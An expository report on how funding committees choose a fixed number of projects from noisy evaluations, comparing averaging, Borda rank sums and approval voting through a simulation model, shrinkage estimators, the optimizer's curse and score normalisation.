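# Choosing a Fixed Number of Projects from Noisy Evaluations: Summed Ranks, Averaged Scores and Approval Votes

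## The selection problem and the model used to study it

Organisations that fund projects usually receive more proposals than they can fund. Suppose a company's innovation committee has three executives, 100 proposals and a budget for ten. Each executive reads every proposal and estimates its worth. Their estimates differ because many proposals fall outside all three executives' expertise, but the committee still has to agree on one list of ten. It could average the estimates, have each executive rank all 100 proposals and add up the ranks, or count how many executives would approve each proposal. These procedures can produce three different lists from the same estimates.

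Grant agencies, venture funds and cities that let residents choose public projects face versions of the same problem. Statistics is relevant because the executives' evaluations are in effect noisy measurements that someone has to combine. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many opinions into one decision, supplies rules for counting ranks and votes. Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024), in *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, simulated a committee of this kind and found that adding up ranks often picks the more valuable portfolio. The final version appeared in *Organization Science* (Böttcher and Klingebiel, 2025).

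A budget that funds one proposal in ten is realistic. *Selection Regimes and Selection Errors*, by Sharapov and Dahlander, examines AppCampus, a Finnish accelerator funded by Microsoft and Nokia that gave phone app developers grants of €20,000 to €70,000. AppCampus accepted roughly 10% of the proposals it received.

### Approving and selecting

Much of the earlier theory of fallible committees concerns a different task, accepting or rejecting a single project. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) model a committee that accepts a project if at least k of its members approve it. Good projects make a profit and bad ones make a loss, and each member is more likely to approve a good project than a bad one. The members share the same goal and differ only in judgement, and each reports only a yes or no.

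Raising k keeps out more bad projects but also more good ones, so the best k depends on how often members make each kind of mistake and how serious each kind is. The effect can be large. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two people who would each approve a project half the time approve it only a quarter of the time if both must agree. Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is the best requirement when members make the two kinds of mistake equally often and a project picked blindly would break even on average.

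A committee that decides by majority vote can approve more projects than its budget covers. For example, each member of a three-person committee might approve 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If p is one member's chance of approving a project, the committee's chance is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is 78% for good projects and 22% for bad ones. The committee is more accurate than any single member, but out of 100 proposals, half of them good, it accepts about 50 when it can fund only ten.

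Better judgement would not remove the difficulty. If half the proposals are worth funding on their own merits, a committee that never erred would approve 50 and still have 40 too many. Under a fixed budget a project has to beat its rivals as well as clear a threshold, and this changes what counts as a mistake. Funding a modestly profitable project is correct when the money has no other use. When it takes the place of a better one, it costs the organisation the difference in quality between the two. (Swapping the tenth-best project for the eleventh-best therefore costs very little, though a strict count of right and wrong decisions would record two errors.)

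Csaszar and Eggers (2013), in *Organizational Decision Making*, built on the work that Sah and Stiglitz began. They compared a single decision maker, delegation to experts, majority voting and averaging as the breadth of knowledge inside a firm varied. Their firm still judged each project in isolation. When delegation was unsuitable, either voting or averaging could perform best, depending on the breadth of knowledge. Böttcher and Klingebiel kept the same projects and evaluators but added a budget, under which the organisation must choose exactly m out of n projects. The projects then compete, so their order matters, which makes ranking worth testing too.

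### How the model produces judgements

Each simulated case starts with n = 100 projects. The simulation gives every project a true quality q, drawn uniformly from −5 to 5. A project with negative quality is not worth doing, and the average project is worth nothing. No evaluator observes q directly.

Each project also has a type t, drawn uniformly from 0 to 10, which is its position on a line of knowledge domains. An evaluator's expertise e is a point on the same line. At a pharmaceutical company, the line might run from one disease area to another, with each board member most reliable near their own speciality. Ge, Böttcher and colleagues (2024) explain in *A knapsack for collective decision-making*, a later paper that uses the same set-up, that the positions are only labels and that the distance between the project and the evaluator is what matters. Economists call this a Hotelling-type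 model, after Harold Hotelling, who in 1929 studied competition between shops along a street.

The evaluator then perceives

perceived quality = q + error,

where the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation |t − e|. Take an evaluator at position 5 and a project of type 8 whose true quality is 2. The standard deviation is 3, so about two times in three the evaluator perceives something between −1 and 5, and otherwise the estimate is further off than that. For a project of type 5 the same evaluator makes no error at all, which is generous to the evaluator. Errors have no lean in either direction, and each evaluator's error is a separate draw.

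Knowledge breadth, β, fixes where the evaluators stand. The model spaces them evenly from 5 − β to 5 + β, so three evaluators sit at 5 − β, 5 and 5 + β. At β = 0 all three are at 5. At β = 5 they are at 0, 5 and 10. The standard deviations of their errors follow directly:

| Project type | β = 0 (evaluators at 5, 5, 5) | β = 5 (evaluators at 0, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 7.5 |
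| 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 5 |
| 10 | 5, 5, 5 | 10, 5, 0 |

In the β = 0 column, the three evaluators are equally good on any one project, but the noise in their evaluations varies between projects. All three judge a project of type 5 perfectly and a project of type 0 or 10 very badly. The noise for types 0 and 10 has a standard deviation of 5, while the true qualities have a standard deviation of only about 2.9. Ge and colleagues likewise note that, in their model, when everyone shares one expertise, nobody is well placed to assess the projects far from it.

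Unequal noise is especially harmful when the committee is trying to select the top few projects. To be among the best ten of 100, a project must be worth roughly 4 or more. A single evaluator at position 5 perceives a worthless project (q = 0) as better than 4 about three times in 100,000 if the project is of type 6, but 21% of the time if it is of type 10. An evaluator's highest estimates therefore come disproportionately from unfamiliar projects. Some of these estimates exceed 5, the maximum value of any project in the model, so they must contain errors. The evaluators report what they perceive without correcting for this, so the aggregation rule has to use the uncorrected estimates.

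Spreading the evaluators out reduces the average distance between a project and its nearest evaluator, but it makes the evaluators less accurate on average. At β = 5 the nearest evaluator is on average 1.25 away from a project, and never more than 2.5, compared with an average of 2.5 at β = 0. But the two outer evaluators are now far from most projects, so the standard deviation of the error, averaged over all projects and all three evaluators, rises from 2.5 to about 4.2. An organisation can benefit from the spread if it knows which evaluator to rely on for each project, but if it weights all three equally, the less accurate estimates count as much as the more accurate ones.

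### Three ways to turn the judgements into a portfolio

Averaging selects the m projects with the highest mean perceived quality. Under the rank sum, which social choice theorists call the Borda count, each evaluator gives a project one point for every project they rank below it, and the rule selects the m projects with the most points. Approval voting lets each evaluator approve any number of projects and selects the m projects with the most approvals. In this model, evaluators approve every project whose perceived quality is above zero. Under any of the rules, if ties leave more than one possible portfolio, one is chosen at random.

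All three rules start from the same perceived qualities. Suppose an evaluator perceives three projects at 4.1, 3.9 and −0.2. Under averaging, the evaluator reports those numbers. Under the rank sum, the evaluator reports only their order, so the narrow gap between the first two counts as much as the wide gap between the second and third. Under approval voting, the evaluator approves the first two but not the third. Since the evaluators are equally accurate under all three rules, any difference in results comes from the rule. Outside the model, accuracy may depend on the rule, because a person who ranks 100 proposals may judge them differently from a person who scores them one at a time.

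### Portfolio value and its ceiling

Böttcher and Klingebiel measure a rule by its portfolio value, this report's term for the summed true quality of the m selected projects, averaged over many simulated cases. They use simulation because the general problem has no tractable formula. Their main results use 200,000 cases per setting, and each case has new projects and new errors.

Two reference points help in interpreting the results. Picking projects at random gives a portfolio value of zero, because the average project is worth zero. The upper limit is the value obtained by seeing every q and picking the m best projects, and it has an exact formula.

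Let quality run from q_low to q_high. If n values fall uniformly at random on that range, they divide it into n + 1 gaps, and by symmetry the gaps have the same expected length. The i-th smallest value therefore lies, on average, a fraction i/(n + 1) of the way up. The m best projects are those with i running from n + 1 − m to n. The mean of those i's is (2n + 1 − m)/2, so the selected projects lie on average a fraction (2n + 1 − m)/(2n + 2) of the way up the range. Converting that fraction back into quality and multiplying by the number of projects gives the ceiling:

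m × [q_low + (q_high − q_low) × (2n + 1 − m)/(2n + 2)]

With n = 100 and m = 10, the fraction is 191/202, or 0.946. The average selected project is worth 4.46, and all ten together are worth 44.6. With m = 30, the fraction is 171/202, the average falls to 3.47, and the total is 104.0. No rule can beat these figures on average, and any rule that relies on noisy evaluators will usually fall short of them.

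The quality a project needs to merit funding depends on the budget. The tenth-best of 100 projects has an expected quality of 4.0 and the thirtieth-best 2.0, so a project worth 3 is a poor choice when there is money for ten and a good one when there is money for thirty. The ceiling rises until m = 50, where it reaches about 124, and then declines because only loss-making projects remain. A larger pool of candidates also raises the ceiling, but with quickly diminishing returns. For an organisation choosing a single project, going from 10 candidates to 100 raises it only from 4.1 to 4.9.

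### What the model leaves out

In the model, evaluators report their estimates honestly rather than inflating them to get a favourite funded. They do not confer, so they neither spread errors nor learn from better-informed colleagues. Projects are independent, so the value of funding two proposals is the sum of their separate values, even if they are for nearly the same product. The budget and the pool of proposals are set outside the model and do not depend on the selection rule. The pool can respond to the rule in practice. Sharapov and Dahlander report that when the AppCampus accelerator put more weight on applicants' track records, some previously successful entrepreneurs submitted marginal projects on which they had spent less effort.

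Böttcher and Klingebiel also assume that all disagreement is error. Ge and colleagues separate two reasons why groups might value a project differently. A group may lack the knowledge to assess a large renewable-energy plant, or it may understand the plant but stand to lose a sacred site to it, while another group stands to gain jobs. Only the first reason involves a mistake. Because Böttcher and Klingebiel leave out the second, they can call one portfolio better than another without first deciding whose interests count.

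Finally, the model assumes that every project costs the same, so the budget is a number of projects. Ge and colleagues drop this assumption, which turns the task into a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most value into a limited capacity. They illustrate it with five items and a capacity of 15. The best selection is worth 30 and leaves three units of capacity unused, while another selection fills the capacity exactly but is worth only 28. When costs differ, funding projects from the top of a ranked list until the money runs out can miss the best portfolio, even if the list contains no errors.

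## Averaging numerical estimates

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose that each evaluator's error about a project has variance σ². The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of N errors has variance Nσ². Dividing that sum by N divides its variance by N², which gives

variance of the mean = σ²/N.

The standard deviation therefore falls with the square root of N. If three evaluators each make errors with a standard deviation of 3, the error in their mean has a standard deviation of about 1.7, and nine evaluators would reduce it to 1. Errors cancel less when evaluators make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all read the same market report. If any two evaluators' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. With ρ = 0.3, averaging three evaluators reduces the variance to 53% of a single evaluator's, compared with 33% if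 their errors were independent. Böttcher and Klingebiel assume independent errors, so in their model averaging reduces the standard deviation by the full factor of √N.

### When no rule can beat the mean

No other use of the same estimates does better than the mean if the errors are independent and normal, with the same σ for every evaluator and every project, and the committee has no reason to favour any project before it sees the estimates.

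With normal errors, the likelihood of a project's N estimates depends on q only through the factor exp[−N(x̄ − q)²/2σ²], where x̄ is their mean. Once the committee knows x̄, it can learn nothing more about q from the individual estimates. For example, estimates of 1, 3 and 5 provide the same information about q as three estimates of 3.

A project's expected quality given x̄ increases with x̄, whatever the distribution of quality, because a higher mean makes any higher value of q more likely relative to any lower one. Since σ and N are the same for every project, the same increasing function converts each mean into an expected quality, so ranking projects by their means also ranks them by expected quality.

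The expected value of a portfolio is the sum of the expected qualities of its projects. The m projects with the highest means therefore make up the best portfolio that anyone could choose from these estimates. A rule that counts ranks or approvals starts from the same estimates and also ends with some set of m projects, so it can tie with averaging but not beat it. (The rank sum does tie when there is only one evaluator.)

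Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, trace the result for a single winner to the statistician R. R. Bahadur, who proved in 1950 that picking the candidate with the largest sample mean is the best of all rules that treat the candidates alike. They also show that, under equal noise, the organisation should select the same projects whether it wants the highest expected quality or the best chance of including members of the true top group.

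Even the best rule can make many mistakes. Gu and Koenker calculate that when quality and noise are both normal with equal variance, about 53% of the candidates selected as the top 10% do not belong there. The share falls to 30% when the variance of quality is five times that of the noise, as it would be if an organisation averaged the scores of five such evaluators instead of relying on one. Most of the remaining mistakes do little harm, because four-fifths of the wrongly selected candidates lie within half a standard deviation of the cut-off.

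### The optimizer's curse

A committee may also use the averages to forecast what its portfolio will be worth, but that forecast will be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is worth an average of 0.85 less than its estimate. The bias comes entirely from the selection, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive.

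The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction gives 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. The highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option, and that the choice itself may be sound. It is sound when the noise is equal across projects, because every project with the same mean then needs the same downward correction, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The committee will be disappointed by the results even though it made the best choice it could.

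Unequal noise also affects the order of the projects. A single evaluator's highest estimates tend to come from unfamiliar projects, and averaging reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model with a knowledge breadth of zero, the error in the mean of three estimates still has a standard deviation of 5/√3, or about 2.9, for a project of type 10, and roughly 12% of such projects average more than 5. The true quality of these projects is only about 3.2 on average, too low for the best ten of 100. Yet averaging ranks them all above every type 5 project, which the evaluators judge without error, even one truly worth 4.9. Adding evaluators would help, but it reduces all the errors in proportion, so the most inflated averages would still come from the least familiar projects.

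### Shrinking the averages

A committee that knows how noisy each average is can correct for it. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayes' rule before choosing, an attitude they call "disciplined skepticism". If quality follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ² before anyone evaluates the projects, the expected quality of a project with mean estimate x̄ is

x̄ × τ²/(τ² + σ²/N).

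Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each average towards the mean of all projects. The multiplier is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from real differences in quality. It is close to 1 when evaluators see a project clearly and close to 0 when their errors swamp the differences between projects. Here are two projects under the formula, with three evaluators and τ² = 8.33, the variance of quality in Böttcher and Klingebiel's model:

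| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three estimates | 4.5 | 3 |
| Evaluation noise, σ | 5 | 1 |
| Variance of the average, σ²/N | 8.33 | 0.33 |
| Multiplier | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Expected quality | 2.25 | 2.88 |

Averaging picks A, but B has the higher expected quality. A would need an average of about 5.8 to match it. B's advantage is modest, and the normal formula gives it a 62% chance of being the more valuable of the two. The formula is only approximate for the model, where quality is uniform rather than normal, but the exact expected qualities, about 2.5 for A and 3.0 for B, also favor B.

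The preference for B also depends on the organisation's aim. A's quality is very uncertain, so A has about a 20% chance of being worth more than 4, compared with about 2% for B. A funder who cared only about finding outstanding projects would choose A. Gu and Koenker show that when some scores are noisier than others, a ranking suited to one aim can do much worse on another. In one of their examples, 85% of the candidates are worth −1, 10% are worth 0.5 and 5% are worth 5, and the task is to find the top 5%. Ranking candidates by the probability that they are worth more than zero finds 39% of this top group, while ranking them by the probability that they belong to it finds 69%, because the second method places candidates with high but noisy scores higher.

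Expected quality is the right criterion for maximising a portfolio's value, because the portfolio's expected value is the sum of its projects' expected qualities. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) use a different criterion. They consider simple averages, which many funders use to rank proposals, easy to understand but "not optimal for ranking", and they fit a statistical model that shrinks the scores. They then order the proposals by expected rank, the position each would hold on average given the remaining uncertainty, because the shrunken scores alone do not account for that uncertainty. That is a good reason if the aim is an accurate ranking, but the shrunken scores are enough for an organisation that wants the most valuable portfolio, because uncertainty about a project does not change its expected contribution.

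The harder problem is estimating σ and τ². Subtracting the part due to noise from the variance of all the projects' averages gives a fair estimate of τ². The obvious way to estimate σ is from how much the evaluators disagree about a project, but three estimates are very few. If the true σ is 5, the standard deviation of three estimates is below 2.5 in about 22% of cases. The formula would then take less than a fifth off the project's average when it should take off half.

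Statisticians have tried to make the correction less sensitive to wrong assumptions. Gu and Koenker estimate the whole distribution of quality from the scores instead of assuming it is normal. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method for series of experiments that gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor on top of a common one, so a badly chosen prior does less harm. Both approaches still require some knowledge of how noisy each score is.

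### Weights, medians and trimmed means

Noise can also differ between evaluators who judge the same project. The standard solution is to weight each estimate by 1/σ², where σ now depends on both the evaluator and the project. This gives the smallest error variance of any weighted mean. Ge and colleagues include this method in their comparison of aggregation methods, and add that an evaluator with no error should get all the weight.

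Inverse-variance weighting can reduce the error considerably. When the evaluators are at 0, 5 and 10, their errors on a project of type 2.5 have standard deviations of 2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The error in the plain mean has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the committee would do better to use the estimate of either nearer evaluator alone. Inverse-variance weights give those two 47% each and the distant one 5%, which lowers the standard deviation to 1.7.

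At a knowledge breadth of zero these weights are all equal and change nothing. The noise then differs only between projects, and for that the committee needs shrinkage. It can apply both corrections at once. If x_j is evaluator j's estimate and σ_j that evaluator's noise on the project, the expected quality is

Σ(x_j/σ_j²) / (1/τ² + Σ1/σ_j²).

If errors and quality are normally distributed, selecting the projects with the highest values of this expression maximises expected portfolio value even under unequal noise, for the same reason that selecting by the plain mean does under equal noise. So when the rank sum beats averaging, it beats an uncorrected average. A committee that knew all the σ's and the distribution of quality would not need ranks.

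Few committees know enough about their evaluators' expertise to weight their estimates by it. Ge and colleagues note that groups would first have to disclose their expertise, and evaluators may not notice when a project lies outside their competence. Robust means avoid this problem because they limit the influence of extreme estimates regardless of who made them. The median takes the middle estimate. A trimmed mean drops the p highest and p lowest estimates and averages the rest. A winsorized mean instead replaces each of those estimates with its nearest remaining neighbour before averaging. For estimates of −1, 2, 3, 5 and 16, the plain mean is 5, the median 3, the trimmed mean with p = 1 about 3.3, and the winsorized mean 3.4. With three evaluators and p = 1, the trimmed and winsorized means both equal the median.

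This protection can reduce precision. If three evaluators make normally distributed errors with equal variance, the variance of their median is about 35% larger than that of their mean. Ge and colleagues show the effect on selection with two projects, worth 1 and 2, and a budget for one. Tossing a coin would yield 1.5 on average. At a knowledge breadth of zero, one evaluator at position 5 achieves 1.63, the mean of three evaluators 1.70 and the mean of seven 1.78. The median of three falls between the single evaluator and the mean of three. As the evaluators spread out, the mean performs steadily worse, eventually falling below the single evaluator, while the median at first improves.

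Böttcher and Klingebiel compare ranking and averaging to the median and the mean, since ranks, like the median, limit the effect of one wild estimate. (In their three-project illustration, a single estimate of −11.7 is enough to make averaging miss the best project.) The analogy holds only partly, because the median depends on how an estimate compares with other evaluators' estimates of the same project, whereas a rank depends on how it compares with the same evaluator's estimates of other projects. At a knowledge breadth of zero, the errors on any one project all come from the same normal distribution, and the mean does better than the median with such errors. Any advantage for ranks in that setting therefore has to come from the comparison between projects.

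### Evaluators who use the scale differently

All of this assumes that a score of 3 means the same thing from every evaluator. But some people score generously and others harshly, and some use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. If everyone evaluates every project, generosity doesn't change the order, because an evaluator who adds two points to every score raises all the averages by the same amount. Differences in spread can change it, because an evaluator whose scores run from 1 to 10 affects the gaps between the averages much more than one whose scores run from 5 to 7.

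The usual remedy is the z-score. The committee subtracts each evaluator's mean from their scores and divides the results by that evaluator's standard deviation. Each evaluator's scores then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the committee averages them for each project. It doesn't need to know anyone's expertise, but it does need enough scores from each evaluator to calculate a reliable mean and standard deviation.

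In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model, where nobody misuses the scale, z-scores would have the useful side effect of reducing the influence of evaluators who are far from most projects. These evaluators make larger errors, so their scores are more spread out, and z-scores divide by that spread. With evaluators at 0, 5 and 10, the two outer ones would count for about 63% as much as the central one. Inverse-variance weighting also gives noisier scores less weight, but the z-score adjustment is the same for every project, including those on which an outer evaluator is the expert.

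When evaluators see different projects, differences in their generosity can distort the averages. An evaluator's low mean may reflect strictness or a poor set of projects, but converting scores to z-scores corrects for it as if it were always strictness. Heyard and colleagues instead estimate each evaluator's strictness together with the quality of the projects, so that a low score from a habitually strict evaluator counts less against a project. These estimates are noisy, though, when each evaluator gives only a few scores. John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that his team tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

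### Can scores be worth more than their order?

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, which quotes Langford's remark, prove that scores can contain useful information beyond their order, even without assumptions about how people use the scale. Difficulties like those above have led many researchers to conclude the opposite.

The analysis starts with two items and two reviewers. Each reviewer scores a different item, assigned at random. A reviewer's score can be any increasing function of the item's true value, and an adversary may choose both functions to defeat the method. Since each reviewer sees only one item, the rankings contain no comparisons, and a method that uses only rankings can do no better than guessing at random.

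No fixed rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip. The natural rule, picking the item with the higher score, is right only half the time if one reviewer always scores higher than the other, because it then picks whichever item that reviewer scored. Any other fixed rule must sometimes pick the item with the lower score. The adversary can then give both reviewers the same honest scale and choose true values that produce those scores, so the rule is wrong at least half the time.

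Wang and Shah avoid this problem by randomizing. Their estimator picks the item with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, where w rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap between the scores grows, for example w = gap/(1 + gap). The choice is close to a coin toss when the gap is small and becomes nearly certain as the gap grows.

To see why this works, suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.3, and one reviewer reports true values while the other adds 1. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. The gap of 1.5 favours the better item, and the estimator is correct with probability 0.8. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The gap then favours the worse item, but it is only 0.5, so the estimator is still correct with probability 0.33. The two assignments are equally likely, so the estimator is right 57% of the time overall.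 The same thing happens with any pair of increasing functions, because each reviewer would give the better item a higher score than the worse one. The gap is therefore always larger when it favours the better item.

The result also holds when the scores are noisy, provided the errors are independent and come from the same distribution. Wang and Shah then extend the idea to longer lists, in a setting where each reviewer reports without error on one pair of items and some pairs go unreviewed. Their estimator starts with an order that agrees with all the reported comparisons, then uses the scores to decide whether to swap neighbouring items when the swap wouldn't contradict any comparison. If all true orders are equally likely beforehand, the estimator recovers the complete true order more often than any method based on rankings alone.

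The gains are small. In a simulation with two items and one reviewer who adds 1 to every score, the estimator has an error rate of about 45%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. When the reviewers are well calibrated, its error rate is about 37%, while choosing the item with the higher score would produce no errors. The improvement shrinks on longer lists because the estimator only swaps neighbouring items.

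The theorem also does not show that averaging beats the rank sum. Wang and Shah prove that the plain mean, like the other fixed rules they consider, can do no better than a coin flip in the worst case. Their estimator improves on this by filling in comparisons missing from the rankings, but none are missing when every committee member ranks every project. Such a committee's problem is errors in the rankings themselves. An organisation using the estimator would also have to accept sometimes funding the lower-scoring of two projects by lot, and explain this to the applicant who scored higher.

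## Summing ranks

If evaluator j puts project i at position pos_j(i), counting from 1 for the best, the project's score under the rank sum is

Σ_j [n − pos_j(i)].

With 100 projects, an evaluator's first choice earns 99 points, the second earns 98, and the last earns none. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed summing these points in eighteenth-century France. According to Böttcher and Klingebiel, the University of New South Wales now uses the method to combine three international league tables of universities.

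The score also counts a project's wins in head-to-head comparisons with other projects. Evaluator j places n − pos_j(i) projects below project i, and each of these is one win for i. With three evaluators and 100 projects, each project takes part in 3 × 99 = 297 comparisons, so a score of 249 means that it won 84% of them. The average score is 148.5, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. Evaluators don't have to make the comparisons one at a time, since a complete ranking of 100 projects implies all 4,950 pairwise comparisons.

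### What a ranking keeps and what it loses

A ranking omits the distances between an evaluator's estimates, but it still contains indirect evidence about them, as Maskin (2025) shows in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Suppose an observer has no prior reason to treat the options x, y and z differently, and then learns that an evaluator ranks x above y. If z lies between them, x and y are the highest and lowest of three values, whereas if z lies below both, they are only the highest and the middle. The expected gap between x and y is therefore larger when another option is ranked between them.

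On a long list, many projects separate a strong one from a weak one, and a project's position says a good deal about the evaluator's estimate. This is roughly what an estimate earns from an evaluator at position 5 in Böttcher and Klingebiel's model, with 100 projects on the list:

| Estimate | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, out of 99 | 50 | 67 | 83 | 93 | 97 | 98 |

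Points rise almost linearly with the estimate from 0 to 4, so ranking loses little information there. They flatten at higher estimates, and going from 6 to 10 adds only about five points. But no project in the model is worth more than 5, so the part of an estimate above 5 is error anyway.

The flattening also prevents any one estimate, however extreme, from moving a project by more than n − 1 points, the distance from last place to first. Averaging has no such limit. With three evaluators, an estimate that is wrong by 30 shifts the project's mean by 10, the full range of true quality.

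The drawback of summing ranks is that a project's score depends on which other projects are on the list. Maskin gives an example with three options. Suppose 45 of 100 evaluators rank x first, z second and y third, while the other 55 rank y first, x second and z third. Then x gets 145 points and y gets 110. If the 45 move z to the bottom, x stays at 145 but y rises to 155 and wins, although nobody has changed the order in which they rank x and y.

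The economist Kenneth Arrow's "independence of irrelevant alternatives" condition forbids such reversals. Maskin considers it too strict, because z's position was evidence that the 45 saw a large gap between x and y. His weaker condition lets the group's order of two options also depend on how many options each person places between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition and a few mild requirements, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. For a funding committee, this means that where evaluators rank a weak proposal can determine which of two strong ones gets the money, and an evaluator who notices this can exploit it.

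### An example with three projects

Böttcher and Klingebiel use a small example to explain the advantage of ranks. Three evaluators, all at position 5, judge projects of types 10, 5 and 0, and the organisation can fund one.

| Project | True quality | Noise, σ | Three estimates | Mean | Median | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7.1, −11.7, 4.4 | −0.07 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 3 |
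| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5.5, −4.1, −1.8 | −0.13 | −1.8 | 2 |

The first and third evaluators rank project 1 first, giving it two points each, and the second ranks it last, giving it none. Project 1 wins with four points, and the rank sums put all three projects in their true order, as do the medians. Averaging selects project 2 because the second evaluator's estimate of −11.7 makes project 1's mean negative. An estimate of −4.2 would have had the same effect on the ranking, since it would also have put project 1 last.

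Averaging's choice of project 2 was the better decision given the estimates, even though project 1 turned out to be worth more. Project 2 is of type 5, so the evaluators judged it without error, and an organisation that knew the noise levels would have known that it was worth exactly 2. Project 1's mean of −0.07 comes from three very noisy estimates, and shrinkage leaves its expected quality at about zero. Given these estimates, the chance that project 1 is worth more than project 2 is only about 22%.

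The example also depends on an unusually large error. The second evaluator's estimate of project 1 was 14.7 too low, almost three standard deviations, and an error that large in either direction occurs about once in 300 estimates. The example still shows how a ranking limits the effect of one wild estimate. Whether this raises the value of a portfolio depends on how often wild estimates help bad projects and how often they hurt good ones, which can't be determined from a single case.

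### Noise pulls a project towards the middle

An evaluator ranks project i above project k when q_i plus its error exceeds q_k plus its error. The difference between two independent normal errors is itself normal, with variance σ_i² + σ_k². The probability that i beats k is therefore

Φ((q_i − q_k)/√(σ_i² + σ_k²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding this probability up over all rivals gives the number of points that the project can expect from one evaluator.

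This is a version of the model of comparative judgement that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed in the 1920s. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) models evaluators who form a noisy score for each item and report only the sorted order. It notes that researchers commonly give all the errors the same distribution. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model the errors have different distributions, which matters a great deal here.

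As σ_i grows, the fraction inside Φ shrinks towards zero, and the probability of winning moves towards one half. For example, against a rival worth 0 with noise 2.5, a project worth 4 wins 95% of the time if the evaluator judges the project without error, and 76% of the time if the evaluator's noise on it is 5. A good project has many more rivals below it than above it, so it loses more wins to noise than it gains.

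Averaged over all the rivals in the model, with the evaluator at position 5, the effect on a project worth 4 is as follows:

| Project worth 4 | Chance of beating a random rival | Expected points, out of 99 | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 5 (σ = 0) | 84% | 83 | 4 |
| Type 10 (σ = 5) | 73% | 73 | 4 |

Noise does not change the expected estimate, but it lowers the expected score by ten points. On average, the type 10 project scores about the same as a type 5 project worth only about 2.6. A well-informed committee would shrink its averages in a similar way, but it would need to know σ. Summing ranks does not require this, because the evaluators' own inconsistency produces the shrinkage.

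When ranks are summed, a project needs support from all three evaluators to displace a good one that they know well. A type 5 project worth 4 gets about 83 points from each evaluator, or 249 in total. A rival that two evaluators rank first has 198 points, so it needs more than 51 from the third, who must therefore also place it in the top half of the list. Under averaging, estimates of 16, 0 and −1 would be enough, because their mean is 5. When ranks are summed, those estimates get only about 190 points.

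A worthless type 10 project beats the type 5 project in about 8% of cases under averaging and about 3% under the rank sum. But the rank sum also puts excellent projects in unfamiliar fields at a disadvantage. A type 10 project worth 5 should beat the type 5 project, and it does so 64% of the time under averaging but only about 40% under the rank sum.

The exchange still tends to favour ranks because wrongly replacing a project can lose more value than wrongly keeping it. No project is worth more than 5, so wrongly keeping the project worth 4 loses at most 1. Wrongly replacing it with a worthless project loses 4, and nine out of ten type 10 projects are worth less than 4. If a few projects could be worth 50, the same caution would lose a lot of value.

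The correction is crude in other ways. It has almost no effect on a project of average quality, which can expect about half the points however noisy its evaluations are, and it raises the expected score of a bad project. It therefore handicaps unfamiliar projects mainly near the top of the list, and does little for an organisation that can fund half of its proposals. The correction also does not adjust to the number of evaluators, because the expected rank score per evaluator is the same for a panel of any size. Proper shrinkage weakens as the panel grows, because a large panel's average needs hardly any correction. It multiplies the average for a type 10 project by 0.25 with one evaluator, 0.5 with three and 0.97 with 100.

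Heyard and colleagues use a sum of the same form to order grant proposals. A proposal's expected rank, an idea they credit to Laird and Louis (1989), is 1 plus the sum, over all its rivals, of the probability that the rival is at least as good. They calculate each probability from their fitted model, whereas the rank sum in effect uses the share of evaluators who preferred the rival. That share requires no model, but with three evaluators it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

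### When more rankings lead to the right order

If an organisation could collect unlimited rankings, each project's average score would converge to its expected value. Whether these expected values put the projects in their true order depends on the noise.

Nguyen (2022), in *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data*, proves that the better of two projects has the higher expected score under summed ranks when every error comes from the same distribution, which may be normal or one of many others. Nguyen calls this property Borda consistency. It holds because, with equal noise, the better project is more likely to rank above any third project.

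This can fail when the noise is unequal. A type 5 project worth 3 receives about 75 points on average from an evaluator at position 5, while the type 10 project worth 4 receives 73. An organisation that kept adding evaluators with this expertise would become more and more certain to rank the two projects in the wrong order. The averages of their estimates would approach 3 and 4.

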